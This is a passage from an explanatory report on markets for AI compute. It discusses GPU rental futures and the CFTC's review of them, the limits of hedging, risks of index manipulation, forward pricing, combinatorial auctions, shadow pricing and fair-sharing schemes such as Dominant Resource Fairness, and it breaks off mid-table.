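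Kalshi, a US exchange for trading on the outcome of future events, got to market before CME. Bautzer reported in *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (2026) that Kalshi already offered a similar product by August, and that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, questioned why CME's contracts needed such a long review.

Kalshi's usual product is an event contract, which pays $1 if something happens and nothing if it doesn't. A contract on whether the H100's rent reaches $3 would pay the same at $3.01 as at $5, so it covers a rise only crudely. A company could more closely match a futures contract by buying a series of event contracts. To cover 730 GPU-hours against a rise from $2.50, it could buy 73 contracts at each 10-cent step, starting at $2.60. If the rent reached $3.00, the contracts at five steps would pay a total of $365, the same as one futures contract. The company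 would pay for the event contracts in advance, but it would owe nothing more if the rent fell.

A futures contract could also track a basket of chips. In October, Injective, a blockchain network for financial trading, launched an index of the rents on five Nvidia GPUs that traders can take positions on, according to Bulusu (2026) in *Injective launches 'Super Intelligence Compute Index' tracking GPU rentals*. A basket needs weights but no exchange rate between the chips, just as a stock index can combine an airline and a bank without one. But it's a weak hedge for someone who rents only one of the five. With equal weights, a 20% fall in the H100's rent would lower the basket by only 4% if the other rents stayed the same.

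These rivals could split the trading. Traders usually prefer the busiest contract because they can exit it quickly at a fair price, so one H100 contract may eventually take most of the business. Until then, each contract's price is based on less trading.

### What a hedge covers

In this hypothetical example, a company plans to rent 64 linked H100s for a month. It buys 64 contracts of 730 GPU-hours each, or 46,720 GPU-hours in total. Before the rental starts, the index rises by $0.50 per GPU-hour, but the price of a 64-GPU cluster rises by $0.80 per GPU-hour because linked machines have become especially scarce.

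| | Per GPU-hour | For the month |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the company's rent | $0.80 | $37,376 |
| Payment from the futures | $0.50 | $23,360 |
| Extra cost without cover | $0.30 | $14,016 |

The hedge covers 62.5% of the increase, and the rest is basis risk. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* warns that a hedge can fall short if the index doesn't track the capacity a customer uses.

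The mismatch can also cost the company money when rents fall. If the index drops by $0.50 and the cluster price by only $0.20, the company loses $23,360 on the futures and saves $9,344 in rent. It's again $14,016 worse off than planned. Futures exchanges collect losses as they build up, so the company may have to pay the $23,360 before it saves anything on rent.

Buying more contracts would help if cluster prices regularly moved more than the index. The risk that remains after a hedge is:

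Remaining risk = √(P² − 2 × h × ρ × P × X + h² × X²)

The remaining risk is smallest when the number of contracts per GPU is h = ρ × P ÷ X. Here P is the standard deviation of monthly changes in the company's own price, X is the same figure for the index, and ρ is the correlation between the two sets of changes.

Suppose P is 60 cents and X is 50 cents. Without futures, the company's risk is 60 cents an hour. With futures, it depends on the correlation:

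| Correlation | Best number of contracts per GPU | Risk with that number | Risk with one per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 26 cents | 26 cents |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 48 cents | 50 cents |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 57 cents | 66 cents |

If the correlation between a GPU rental index and the price of a company's cluster is 0.9, hedging with futures removes more than half the risk. If the correlation is 0.3, a company that buys one contract per GPU has more risk than if it bought none. Companies will have trouble estimating the correlation for large clusters, because GPU rental indices have a short history and most cluster prices are private.

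The contract also pays out in money and doesn't secure a machine. In the spring of 2026, when half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked had no eight-machine clusters left, a company with profitable futures could still have had nowhere to run its job. The futures might not have been profitable, either. If every provider keeps advertising $2.50 while its machines are full, an index of advertised prices stays at $2.50 and the futures pay nothing. A company that then has to sublet a machine for $4 must cover the extra $1.50 itself. A reservation fixes the price and guarantees the machine, which is a good reason for an AI lab to keep using one.

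Providers have the opposite exposure, so a neocloud can sell futures to protect its income, which might reassure its lenders. But many neoclouds earn most of their income from contracts of a year or more. In November 2026, rents on multi-year contracts fell much faster than hourly prices. A neocloud about to sign such a contract would have recovered only a small part of its loss from futures on the hourly price.

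The futures also extend only 36 months, while many loans and leases last five years. A provider can hedge the later years only by trading new contracts as CME lists them, at prices it can't know yet.

### The CFTC's questions

US law lets an exchange list a new contract either by certifying that the contract follows the rules or by asking the CFTC for approval. Either way, the contract must not be easy to manipulate. If it settles in cash, the settlement price must be reliable, public and timely, and come from a market with enough trading.

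Eight days after CME's announcement, the CFTC issued a request for comment in which it doubted whether compute was fungible, standardized and liquid enough to meet these conditions. It was also concerned that the market was fragmented and that the largest companies might have a lot of power over prices.

Cash settlement removes part of the fungibility problem. All CME H100 contracts for the same month are identical, so traders can buy and sell them without inspecting a cluster. But clusters still differ, so the index publisher has to decide which rentals to include in the index.

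The CFTC asked several questions about advertised prices, because some publishers base all or part of an index on them. A provider could change its advertised price, move machines to or from a marketplace the index covers, or hold back from trading while the publisher collects prices.

In a hypothetical example, a provider has a 10% weight in an H100 index and has sold 20,000 futures contracts. It cuts its advertised price by 50 cents, so the index falls by 5 cents. The provider makes 20,000 × 730 × $0.05, or $730,000, on the futures. If all its machines are already rented, the cut costs it nothing, since no new customer can rent at the lower price.

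If the provider has 1,000 machines on offer, the price cut costs it up to $12,000 a day. The scheme would be very profitable if the contract settled on one day's index. If the contract settled on the average for a 30-day month, the provider would have to keep its price down all month to earn the full $730,000. That would cost it $360,000, so it would still make a profit. Limiting each trader to 2,000 contracts would reduce the gain to $73,000 and make the scheme unprofitable. The index publisher would also have to ignore advertised prices for machines that nobody can rent.

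Completed rentals are harder to fake, but in a quiet market a few of them can determine the index. Two companies working together could move it by renting machines to each other at an off-market price. The CFTC asked how much volume and how many transactions and contributors an index should need. It also asked whether to allow settlement on data it can't check itself, and whether exchanges should have to share information with every provider whose prices go into an index.

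*GPU compute derivatives are put to the test* (Wong and Graham, 2026) compares GPU indices with past manipulation of interest rates and onion prices. Banks used to set the LIBOR interest rate by estimating their own borrowing costs, and some submitted false estimates to profit on contracts that settled against it. A GPU index built from providers' own advertised prices is partly open to the same abuse, because the providers choose the prices that go into it. In the 1950s, two traders gained control of most of the onions in Chicago and manipulated the price so badly that Congress banned onion futures. A provider that owns a large share of the on-demand H100s has some of the same power over the rental price.

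The CFTC also wanted to know how futures might change the rental market. Once money depends on the index, providers might change their advertised prices, how they structure private deals or how they divide machines among customers. Some changes could be good. For example, if lenders started to trust one index, providers might gain by reporting their prices to it.

### Responses and delay

*CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that the CFTC had received more than 100 responses by late October. Kalshi argued for separate contracts on the H100, H200 and B200 instead of a universal unit, because training, inference and the most advanced work create different risks (Bulusu, 2026, *Kalshi backs tailored compute derivatives over universal units*). Kalshi would profit from having more contracts to trade, but its view fits the hardware, since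 an H200 and an H100 have the same arithmetic speed and quite different memory.

Lai (2026) reports in *Ornn AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives* that Ornn asked the CFTC to apply existing law flexibly while keeping its protections against manipulation and distorted settlement prices. Ornn publishes indices, so it has an interest in quick approval.

The Hyperliquid Policy Center, a policy group linked to the crypto exchange Hyperliquid, wanted contracts on token prices as well as GPU rents, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026). It also asked for perpetual futures, with standards for settlement indices, surveillance and risk controls, as Srinivasan (2026) reports in *Hyperliquid urges CFTC to expedite AI compute futures and perpetuals*. A perpetual future never expires, so a trader wouldn't have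 to replace it every month. Typically, buyers make regular payments to sellers when its price is above the index, and sellers pay buyers when it is below, which keeps the price close to the index. A perpetual contract on the H100 would still lose its purpose once customers had moved to newer chips.

The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, sounded sympathetic to the general idea in August, when he said that working spot, forward and derivatives markets tend to develop along with demand for scarce goods, according to GARP's *Can't Get Enough Compute* (2026). But on 21 September the agency told CME that its contracts raised "novel or complex" issues and extended the review by 45 days, to 9 November, so CME missed its 5 October launch. 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026) reports that the main concerns were how the price forms and whether large companies could manipulate it. Silicon Data's chief executive,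 Carmen Li, called the extra review normal for a new kind of derivative.

The new deadline passed without a launch. In mid-November, CME's product page still listed the futures as pending regulatory review and coming "later this year". Nodal and another exchange, Architect, were also still seeking approval on 18 November, according to *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* (Srinivasan, 2026).

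So trading up to that point took place elsewhere, on Kalshi and on crypto platforms such as Injective. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds eye compute futures as brokers prepare for AI derivatives market* reported in October that major commodity brokers were preparing to offer compute derivatives. Interest from hedge funds could increase trading in a new market, but it isn't evidence that neoclouds and AI companies will use it. CME's contracts do not yet have a trading record that would show whether they work as a hedge.

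### Forward prices when nothing can be stored

With oil, the cost of storage limits how far a futures price can rise above today's price. With compute, it doesn't. If an H100 rents for $2.50 today and the futures price for delivery in six months is $5, nobody can buy GPU-hours now and keep them to sell later. The futures price depends instead on what traders expect and on how much they will pay to avoid risk:

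F = E + R

The futures price F is the expected rent on the settlement date, E, plus a risk premium, R, which can be positive or negative. Suppose traders see a 90% chance that the H100 will rent for $2.50 and a 10% chance of a shortage in which it rents for $6. The expected rent is $2.85. If renters fear the shortage more than providers fear a low price, renters might pay $3.05, a premium of 20 cents. If the main worry is that new chips will make the H100 unattractive, providers may accept less than the expected rent.

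Electricity has the same problem, and economists have studied it for longer. Hendrik Bessembinder and Michael Lemmon built a well-known model in *Equilibrium Pricing and Optimal Hedging in Electricity Forward Markets* (2002), which Federico Bandi cites in *(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing* (2026). Their model has power producers, which sell at the wholesale price, and retailers, which buy at that price and sell to households at a fixed one. Both dislike risk. In the usual case, the forward price is:

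F = E − a × variance + b × skewness

Here a and b are positive. The variance measures how much the wholesale price can vary, and the skewness measures how much of that variation comes from occasional high spikes.

Wider variation lowers the forward price. When demand is high, retailers pay more for power but also sell more of it, so they have less need to buy in advance. Producers still want to sell in advance, and they accept a lower price to do so. Spikes raise the forward price. In a heatwave, the wholesale price can rise far above what households pay, and retailers lose money on each extra unit, so they will pay more to buy in advance. Bessembinder and Lemmon found preliminary evidence for this in US markets, where the premium was highest in summer.

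Companies that sell AI by the token resemble electricity retailers, because their revenue rises when customers use more. Companies that charge a flat subscription face higher costs from heavier use but get no extra revenue, so they should be more eager to buy futures, which would push the premium up. Neoclouds with large loans would push it down by selling futures. It isn't clear which side is stronger, and the balance could change between a shortage and a glut.

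This makes compute futures prices harder to interpret than a simple forecast. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour and the contract for a year ahead costs $2.00, traders may expect the price to fall by 50 cents. Or they may expect it to fall by only 30 cents, with providers accepting another 20 cents less to lock in a price. Bandi, whom the CFTC quotes, thinks compute futures could provide useful information, because their price reflects both the cost of building data centres and the value of AI applications. To use that information, an investor would need to estimate the risk premium.

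### Pricing a promise of machine time

A reservation also carries the risk that the provider will fail before delivering the machines. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) presents a model for pricing contracts with this risk and applies it to an H100 forward contract that spans the change from the H100 to the B200.

The model borrows from the pricing of corporate bonds. It treats a provider's failure as an event with a certain probability at each moment, called the default intensity. If the intensity is a constant λ per year, the chance that the provider survives for T years is:

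Chance of survival = e^(−λ × T)

In an example with invented numbers, a customer pays today for an H100-hour to be delivered in two years. The customer expects new chips to have lowered the rent to $2.00 an hour by then. With a failure intensity of 10% a year, the provider has an 82% chance of surviving for two years. If it fails, the customer recovers 30% of the hour's value. The promise is worth (0.82 + 0.18 × 0.30) × $2.00, or about $1.75, before discounting for interest.

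Traders can hedge only some of these risks. The model uses Föllmer–Schweizer hedging, which separates the part of a contract's value that traders can reproduce with other assets from the part they can't. A trader with an H100 forward might offset some of the risk with futures on the H100's rental price, but would have no such hedge against the failure of one small provider.

The exchange's clearing house pays the buyer of a CME contract, so the payment doesn't depend on any one neocloud. But if the buyer's neocloud fails and the buyer loses the machines it rents, the futures pay only if the index has risen.

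### McBee's objection and Friedman's reply

CoreWeave co-founder Brannin McBee objected on Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* podcast (*How CoreWeave Sees the Market for Compute Right Now*) that H100-hours at different clouds aren't equivalent. According to Friedman, McBee contrasted compute with gold, which has a fixed chemical composition, so one ounce is as good as another. Asked whether compute would ever trade as a commodity, McBee said not now, but perhaps later.

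Friedman replies that gold is the wrong comparison. Before CoreWeave, McBee traded natural gas, electricity and farm products, which are not uniform in the way gold is. US gas traders use the price at Henry Hub, a pipeline junction in Louisiana, as their reference, and trade separate contracts, known as basis swaps, on the difference between that price and the price at other delivery points. Electricity prices also vary by place, between peak and off-peak hours, and by whether the seller can interrupt supply.

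He then divides fungibility into three layers. Nvidia's reference design already standardizes much of the physical layer, which includes the chip, network and cooling. A market would have to price differences in the operational layer, such as how well the provider recovers from failures, and in the contractual layer, such as contract length, priority, size and guarantees.

For the company with 64 linked H100s, a basis swap would cover the price change that the futures missed. It would pay the change in the gap between the price of a 64-GPU cluster and the index, which was $0.30 per GPU-hour, or $14,016 in total. But the swap would need a credible published price for 64-GPU clusters, which few providers advertise, and someone willing to take the other side. Gas, by contrast, has pipelines that connect hundreds of trading points and a long record of prices at many of them.

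Oil and electricity support Friedman's general point, but McBee's objection still matters for large customers, because price differences between large clusters may change as much as the index does. Both men could be right, since futures may work well for someone who rents single machines and badly for CoreWeave's biggest customers.

Friedman also concedes that compute "lacks a clean convergence mechanism", meaning something that forces prices across the market closer together. Pipelines and storage do this for gas, and transmission lines and grid operators do it for electricity. Because compute has no established equivalent, he expects the first product to be a cash-settled reference price with wide and messy price differences around it.

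### What holds the index to actual rents

Cash settlement makes the futures price equal the index at expiry because the rules define the final payment that way, but it doesn't make the index match what customers pay. If the index is $3 and most companies are paying $2.50, the contract still settles at $3.

With physical delivery, traders would profit from closing a gap between the futures price and the price of the good itself. If wheat futures are about to expire well above the price of wheat, a trader can sell futures, buy wheat and deliver it. This works only when the delivery rules are good. Poor rules left gaps of 35% in some grain markets after 2005. A cash-settled market relies on its price index instead, and Norwegian salmon futures had a trusted index from the start.

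Some ordinary business decisions pull compute prices together. A small customer who can switch providers in a day or two will leave one that charges too much. Traders could also link the price of futures to the price of longer rentals. Suppose a one-year H100 reservation costs $2.35 an hour and futures for the next 12 months average $3.00. A trader could reserve a GPU, sell one contract for each month and rent the GPU out by the hour. If the GPU earned the index price every hour, the rent and the futures would together bring in $3.00 an hour however the index moved, for a profit of 65 cents an hour. As more traders did this, their selling would push the futures price down.

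In practice, the trade is risky. If the index stays at $3.00 but the trader can rent out the GPU only 70% of the time, it earns an average of $2.10 an hour and the trader loses 25 cents an hour. The provider may also forbid subletting. During a shortage, when the GPU would be easy to rent out, few providers offer one-year reservations. So this trade limits the futures price only loosely, and less effectively than storage does for oil.

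Profiting from futures that are too cheap is even harder. If they average $1.50 while a reservation costs $2.35, a company could buy futures and rent by the hour instead of reserving. Its cost would be about $1.50 plus any difference between its own rent and the index. It would save money as long as machines remained available, but most companies with a long training run won't take that risk.

Compute Desk is working on a more direct link through physical delivery. It raised $45 million in November, in a round led by the investment firm Lightspeed, and plans to spend part of the money on technology for it. If futures sellers could deliver actual GPU-hours, a futures price far above the going rent would attract sellers with machines, and buyers would receive computing time they could use.

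Physical delivery would also bring back the questions that cash settlement avoids. The contract would have to specify the machine in detail, and sellers would deliver the cheapest one that qualified. A contract for one eight-GPU machine might be simple enough to trade, but a company that bought eight contracts to get 64 H100s could receive machines in eight different cities.

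## Auctions and other methods that need no common unit

In a combinatorial auction, a company that needs 64 linked H100s can bid for all 64 as one package. The auctioneer picks the combination of bids with the highest total value. Nobody has to decide how many H100-hours equal a B200-hour, because each bidder puts its own value on each package.

### Why separate prices can fail

Suppose a data centre has two identical blocks of GPUs, A and B. A training firm values the pair at $10 and either block alone at nothing. A chatbot firm wants only one block and values either at $6. The best outcome is for the training firm to get both, because $10 is more than $6.

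No pair of separate prices leads to this outcome. Let p be the price of A and q the price of B. The training firm rents both only if p + q is at most $10. The chatbot firm stays out only if p and q are each at least $6, which makes p + q at least $12.

The market doesn't clear in any other way either. Suppose the chatbot firm rents A. Block B is left over, because it is useless to the training firm on its own, and a leftover good must be free in a market that clears. But if B is free, the chatbot firm won't pay anything for A, so A must be free as well. With both blocks free, the training firm wants the pair, and the two firms together want three blocks. The same reasoning applies if the chatbot firm rents B, or if nobody rents anything.

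If both blocks have the same price, demand jumps from three blocks to one as the price passes $5, and is never two:

| Price of each block | Training firm wants | Chatbot firm wants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| $4.90 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| $5.10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $6.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The training firm's first block is worth nothing to it until it has the second. A perfect standard unit would not solve this problem, because blocks A and B are already identical.

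A bigger market can remove the problem. With four blocks, two training firms and two chatbot firms, a price of $5 per block works. Each chatbot firm takes one block, and one training firm takes the remaining two. The other training firm is no worse off for missing out, since it would have paid exactly what the pair is worth to it. But those two blocks must be linked, and large linked clusters are scarce. One participant in SF Compute's workshop worried about a market with a single cluster and two customers who both want it.

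### What the winner pays

In a combinatorial auction, the auctioneer compares the training firm's bid of $10 for the pair with the chatbot firm's bid of $6 for a single block, and gives both blocks to the training firm. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, a well-known pricing rule, charges each winner the value that the other bidders lose because that winner took part. Without the training firm, the chatbot firm would have won a block it values at $6, so the training firm pays $6 for the pair.

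This rule makes honest bidding the best strategy. The training firm's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. If it bid $7 instead of $10, it would still pay $6. If it bid $5.50, it would miss out on a pair worth $10 to it that it could have bought for $6.

The rule can also produce very low prices. Suppose a second chatbot firm joins and both chatbot firms value a block at $10. They win one block each, because their combined $20 exceeds the training firm's $10. If either had stayed away, the blocks would have been worth at most $10 to the remaining firms, which is what the other chatbot firm gets anyway. Since neither winner reduces the value the others get, both pay nothing, even though the training firm offered $10. An auctioneer can avoid this by making the winners pay at least $10 between them, but each would then have a reason to bid low so that the other pays more of it.

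### The Auctionomics and OneChronos plan

In July 2025, Auctionomics and OneChronos announced that they would build a financial market for GPU compute using combinatorial auctions. Silvia Console Battilana and Paul Milgrom founded Auctionomics, which helped design a US auction that moved radio spectrum from television to mobile services. Milgrom shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in economics for his work on auctions. OneChronos runs auctions of US shares worth more than $6.5 billion a day.

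Share traders on OneChronos can attach conditions to their orders. Markets Media describes an order to buy one stock only if the trader can sell another in the same auction at a minimum price difference. Compute customers could use similar conditions to describe substitutes and timing. In Salmon's example, a bidder might prefer B200s but accept more hours on H100s for slightly less money. The bidder might also need an uninterrupted block of time, or be willing to pause for someone with an urgent job. AI agents would turn a request in ordinary language into a structured bid.

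A drug company's bid might look like this, with invented numbers:

- up to $64,000 for 64 linked B200s for 200 hours, or
- up to $60,000 for 64 linked H100s for 440 hours,
- starting between 1 and 10 March, without a break.

The company wants either package, but not both. Its bid treats 2.2 H100-hours as a substitute for one B200-hour, at a slightly lower total price. A rival with a different job could use a ratio of 1.3 or 4 in the same auction. Bidders know their own jobs, so they are better placed to choose these ratios than a standards body.

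Winning bids would become forward contracts between a buyer and a seller. The companies also hope to eventually let customers bid for packages of compute, electricity and energy storage.

An auction can work without a conversion rate between chips, but it still needs some standard terms and a precise description of what each seller is offering. In Upstarts Media's *The Startup And Nobel Prize Winner Building The First GPU Auction Market*, Console Battilana says "we spent a lot of our time defining what is exactly for sale". Buyers tend to think in tokens, and sellers in clusters and hours. The two firms settled on a basic building block, but Milgrom declined to explain it in detail.

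The founders hinted in September 2025 that the launch was close, but no launch date or auction results seem to have become public since. OneChronos declined to name any participants when Upstarts Media asked. The firms' record in shares and spectrum shows that they can run complicated auctions, but it is weaker evidence that an auction for compute would work, because every ordinary share in a company is the same, and a government selling spectrum can require everyone who wants it to take part.

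Smaller companies have tried simpler formats. Compute Exchange told Upstarts Media that it had held a GPU auction earlier in 2025. In summer 2026, Computable's *Buy and sell GPU hours for the exact weeks you need* (2026) invited sealed bids for H100 nodes from August to the following January. Each bidder chose a number of nodes, the weeks and a price, and winners would pay what they bid. This is easier to understand than VCG, but bidders have to guess what others will offer. In the two-block example, the training firm might bid $6.50 instead of $10 to save money, and lose if the chatbot firm valued a block at $7.

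In August, Fluence (2026) launched auctions in which an AI team describes the cluster it needs and providers compete to supply it. The customer gets a complete package, and the auctioneer doesn't have to fit many customers' packages together. But if two teams want the same cluster, the provider has to decide which request to answer.

### The costs of package bidding

Ten different machines can be combined into 1,023 packages, and 64 into about 18 quintillion. Bidders name only a few of these, but finding the best combination of bids is still NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Good software does solve many large cases, though. OneChronos's chief executive, Kelly Littlepage, says that auctions like these became fast enough for financial markets in 2016, so finding the best combination is probably not the main obstacle to auctioning compute.

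Standard grades would still make the task easier. If 64 machines are interchangeable, a bidder only has to say how many it wants, which leaves 64 possibilities instead of 18 quintillion. Computable's auction simplified bidding this way by offering only H100 nodes.

Bidders also have to know what they need and what it is worth, a central concern of Shneidman, Ng and colleagues in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* (2005). If a job will take between five and nine days, a company that bids for five days may run out of time, while one that offers the same money for nine days is more likely to lose to a bidder who needs less. Valuing the result is even harder, especially for research. A detailed bid also reveals to the auctioneer when an AI lab plans to train its next model and how much it would pay, which the lab may prefer to keep secret.

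The prices can be hard to interpret. In the two-block example, the training firm pays $6 for the pair, or $3 a block, while the chatbot firm bids $6 for one block and gets nothing. The result is correct, but an outsider can't work out from it what one block costs. A lender that wants to know what an H100 is likely to earn would learn more from a simple index of rental prices.

Finally, an auction needs enough bidders at the same time. A provider that keeps 1,000 GPUs idle for a day so that it can auction them gives up $60,000 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. Few providers will do that until many customers take part, and customers have little reason to take part until there are machines to bid for. Littlepage likes to quote Milgrom's remark that "the best auction is the one that people use." Participants in the SF Compute workshop similarly thought that more complicated markets could be more efficient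 but would attract fewer people.

### Sutherland's auction and its successors

People have used auctions to share computers for almost 60 years. *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control* (2011) notes that Ivan Sutherland's *A futures market in computer time* (1968) describes an auction for time on a PDP-1, an early shared computer. The price rose and fell with demand, and the organizers could still give important projects better access, for example by giving them larger budgets. Sutherland's method also avoided the regular swings in use that often came with monthly allowances, probably because people tend to rush to spend an allowance before it expires.

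Computer scientists published several pricing schemes in the late 1960s, but interest soon faded. According to Shneidman and colleagues, the schemes were too complicated for the benefit they brought. One organization usually controlled the whole computer and its users mostly cooperated, so operators put their effort into keeping the machine busy.

Later researchers built new markets every few years, usually without testing them on people who were really competing for machines. Most of these markets used artificial money, which caused its own problems:

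- Heavy users ran out of money and could no longer bid.
- People hoarded money or left with it, so others had less to spend.
- New users arrived with new money, which pushed prices up.
- Owners had little reason to supply machines in return for money they couldn't spend elsewhere.

Shneidman and colleagues suggested using real money, although they expected researchers to object to losing machines to richer colleagues. They also pointed out that a community that uses a market has to state its goals openly, such as putting the machines to their most valuable use or giving small projects a fair chance. Many users may prefer a simple queue to debating those goals.

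Some of these obstacles don't apply to today's rental market. Customers pay in dollars, providers can spend what they earn, and there was real competition in early 2026. But companies still find it hard to predict how long a job will take, and a fixed hourly price is easier to understand than a combinatorial auction.

### Google's internal market

Google tried one of the larger internal markets. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2025; first published in 2009) describes six experimental auctions over several months. About 100 bidders, mostly engineering teams, used budgets from the company to trade about 100 resources, each of which was processor capacity, memory or disk space in a particular cluster.

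A team listed the packages it would accept and the most it would pay for any one of them. For example, it might bid up to $5,000 for 100 processors with matching memory and disk in either of two clusters. Teams could also sell what they no longer needed. To make bidding easier, they could describe their needs in terms of Google's storage and database services, and the website calculated the processor capacity, memory and disk required.

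Google set the starting prices according to how busy each cluster was. One of its formulas was:

Starting price = cost × e^(2 × (u − 0.5))

Here u measures how heavily teams already use the resource, from 0 to 1. A unit that costs Google $10 has a starting price of $5.49 when u is 0.2 and $22.26 when u is 0.9, so teams have a reason to move to less busy clusters.

The auction then ran automatically, in a format called a clock auction:

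1. For each bidder, a program chose the cheapest acceptable package at current prices, or nothing if every package cost more than the bidder's limit.
2. The auctioneer's program added up demand for each resource.
3. It raised the price of every resource for which demand exceeded supply.
4. It repeated these steps until no resource was short.

This took only a few minutes, even with slow code. Every winner paid the same price per unit of a resource, so teams could see which clusters were expensive. Stokely and colleagues rejected VCG because it is hard to compute at this scale and doesn't produce uniform prices.

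This method is fast and gives clear prices, but it can leave machines unused, as the two-block example shows. Suppose both blocks start at $3. The training firm wants both and the chatbot firm wants the cheaper one, so the prices rise by turns until they total more than $10 and the training firm drops out. The chatbot firm gets one block for about $5, the other block stays empty, and the machines produce $6 of value instead of $10. Stokely and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds an acceptable outcome, which may not be the best one.

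The trial did change where teams put their work. Most bids were for space in quieter clusters, and most offers were to sell space in crowded ones. Several large teams sold expensive space and moved. Others paid a large premium to stay, apparently because reorganizing their software would have cost them more. With the auction, managers didn't need to work out which teams could move cheaply, which would have been difficult.

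For three of the auctions, Stokely and colleagues compared winning bids with final prices:

| Auction | Median gap | Average gap | Share of trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of the three | 0.92% | 6.1% | 58.9% |
| Second | 0.25% | 20.8% | 88.2% |
| Third | 0.09% | 2.0% | 50.0% |

The typical bid moved closer to the market price, which Stokely and colleagues attribute to teams becoming more familiar with that price. But the website showed provisional prices during bidding, so some teams may have just copied them. Some teams also learned to profit by buying in one auction and selling in the next, and Google redesigned its budgeting to discourage hoarding.

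In Google's internal auctions, processors in different clusters counted as different goods with different prices, and teams chose which to use. Google could make this work because it owned the machines, set the budgets and wrote the rules. An AI lab could hold similar auctions instead of having a committee ration its GPUs, but a market between rival companies would have no single owner to set the budgets and rules.

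### Shadow prices

Google chose its formula for crowded clusters by judgement. An operator that knows everyone's bids could instead calculate each resource's shadow price, which is the increase in total value from having one more unit of it. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 GPUs but only enough electricity for 800, and the next customer in line would pay $3 an hour more than the cost of the power. An extra GPU is then worth nothing, and enough extra power capacity to run one GPU is worth $3 an hour.

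Grid operators calculate electricity prices for each location in a similar way. *Locational Marginal Pricing of Compute* (Pyltsov and Zeng, 2026) extends the method to requests to an AI model. Its program selects which requests to serve, at which data centre, and which power plants to run. It maximises the value to customers minus the costs of electricity and data transfer, within the limits on GPUs, power and transmission lines. It also assigns a cost of $50,000 per megawatt-hour to cutting off other electricity users, so that AI customers can never outbid households for power.

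Slightly simplified, the price of a request is:

Price = n + E × (v + s) + H × g

- n is the cost of sending the request over the network.
- E is the electricity it uses, and v is the local electricity price.
- s is the shadow price of the data centre's power limit.
- H is the GPU time it uses, and g is the shadow price of GPU time.

E and H include a share of the spare capacity that the operator keeps so that it can answer quickly.

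Suppose 1,000 requests use one GPU-hour and 0.7 kilowatt-hours, electricity costs 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, and other costs are negligible. While some GPUs are idle, g, the price of a GPU-hour, is zero, and the 1,000 requests cost 3.5 cents. If all the GPUs are busy and the most valuable use the operator turns away is worth $2 per GPU-hour, the price of the 1,000 requests rises to about $2.04.

A standard unit would require people to agree on how much weight to give each resource. Shadow prices set these weights automatically and change them with conditions. A resource with spare capacity has a weight of zero, and the one in shortest supply has the most influence on the price. Customers can't easily check the result, though, because it depends on the operator's data and everyone else's bids.

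Pyltsov and Zeng tested their method on a standard model of a small power grid, with three data centres of 25 megawatts each. All three used H100s to run Llama 3.1 70B, and the pattern of demand came from Microsoft Azure's 2024 records. There were three types of request:

- **Conversation** needed a network round trip of at most 50 milliseconds, which only the nearest data centre could provide.
- **Agentic** requests, from software carrying out tasks, allowed 100 milliseconds.
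- **Offline** requests could go anywhere, and customers would pay only 20 to 45 cents per million tokens for them. The range for the other two types was 40 cents to $3.

They then simulated three problems at one data centre: 60% of its GPUs failed, its power limit fell from 25 to 10 megawatts, or the transmission lines to it could carry only 30% of their normal load. These are the results for the busiest hour, with prices per million tokens for customers near that data centre:

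| | Normal | GPU failure | Power limit | Grid problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity per megawatt-hour | $57 | $55 | $56 | $2,413 |
| Price of conversation | $0.007 | $0.400 | $0.316 | $0.270 |
| Price of agentic requests | $0.005 | $0.235 | $0.229 | $0.197 |
| Price of offline requests | $0.006 | $0.262 | $0.255 | $0.219 |
| Share of conversation requests served | 100% | 91% | 97% | 100% |
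| Share of offline requests served | 100% | 72% | 76% | 86% |
| Value lost per day | $0 | $75,500 | $34,500 | $5,030 |

The data centres served every agentic request in all four cases.

In normal conditions, customers pay for little more than electricity. When the GPUs fail, the price of conversational requests rises 57-fold because they can't move to another site. Agentic and offline requests move to the other two data centres and fill them. The operator then turns away the lowest offline bids, which set the value of GPU time there. The grid problem raises the local electricity price 43-fold but does the least damage, partly because much of the work can go elsewhere.

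The figures come from a small demonstration with assumed demand, one model and one kind of GPU, so they don't show how well the method handles a mixture of chips. The program also treats each hour separately, so a customer can't postpone a request until the price falls. Prices like 3.5 cents per GPU-hour are too low to pay for an H100 or a data centre, and Pyltsov and Zeng acknowledge that owners would have to recover the cost of their equipment in some other way.

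Shadow prices also work best when customers buy in small amounts. In the two-block example, the blocks are worth $10 together. A third block would raise the total to $16, a gain of $6, while losing one would lower it to $6, a loss of $4. At $6 each, the training firm would have to pay $12 for a pair worth $10. At $4 each, the two firms would want three blocks, but there are only two. The gap between the two values hardly matters for something as small as a single chatbot request, but it can matter a great deal for a training run that needs a whole cluster.

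### Dominant Resource Fairness

Some organizations would rather share machines equally than sell them to the highest bidder. Hadoop, a widely used system for processing data on many machines, divided each machine into "slots", which were fixed bundles of processor capacity and memory, and gave users equal numbers of them. The slot was a common unit, but it worked badly when jobs needed different mixtures of the two. In *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues found in tests that too many slots overloaded the machines' memory and too few left capacity idle.

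Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF) shares several resources without a common unit or prices. A user's dominant resource is the one of which they use the largest share, and DRF gives all users an equal share of their own dominant resource. In Ghodsi and colleagues' example, two users share nine processors and 18 gigabytes of memory:

| | User 1 | User 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each task needs | 1 processor, 4 GB | 3 processors, 1 GB |
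| Share of all processors per task | 11% | 33% |
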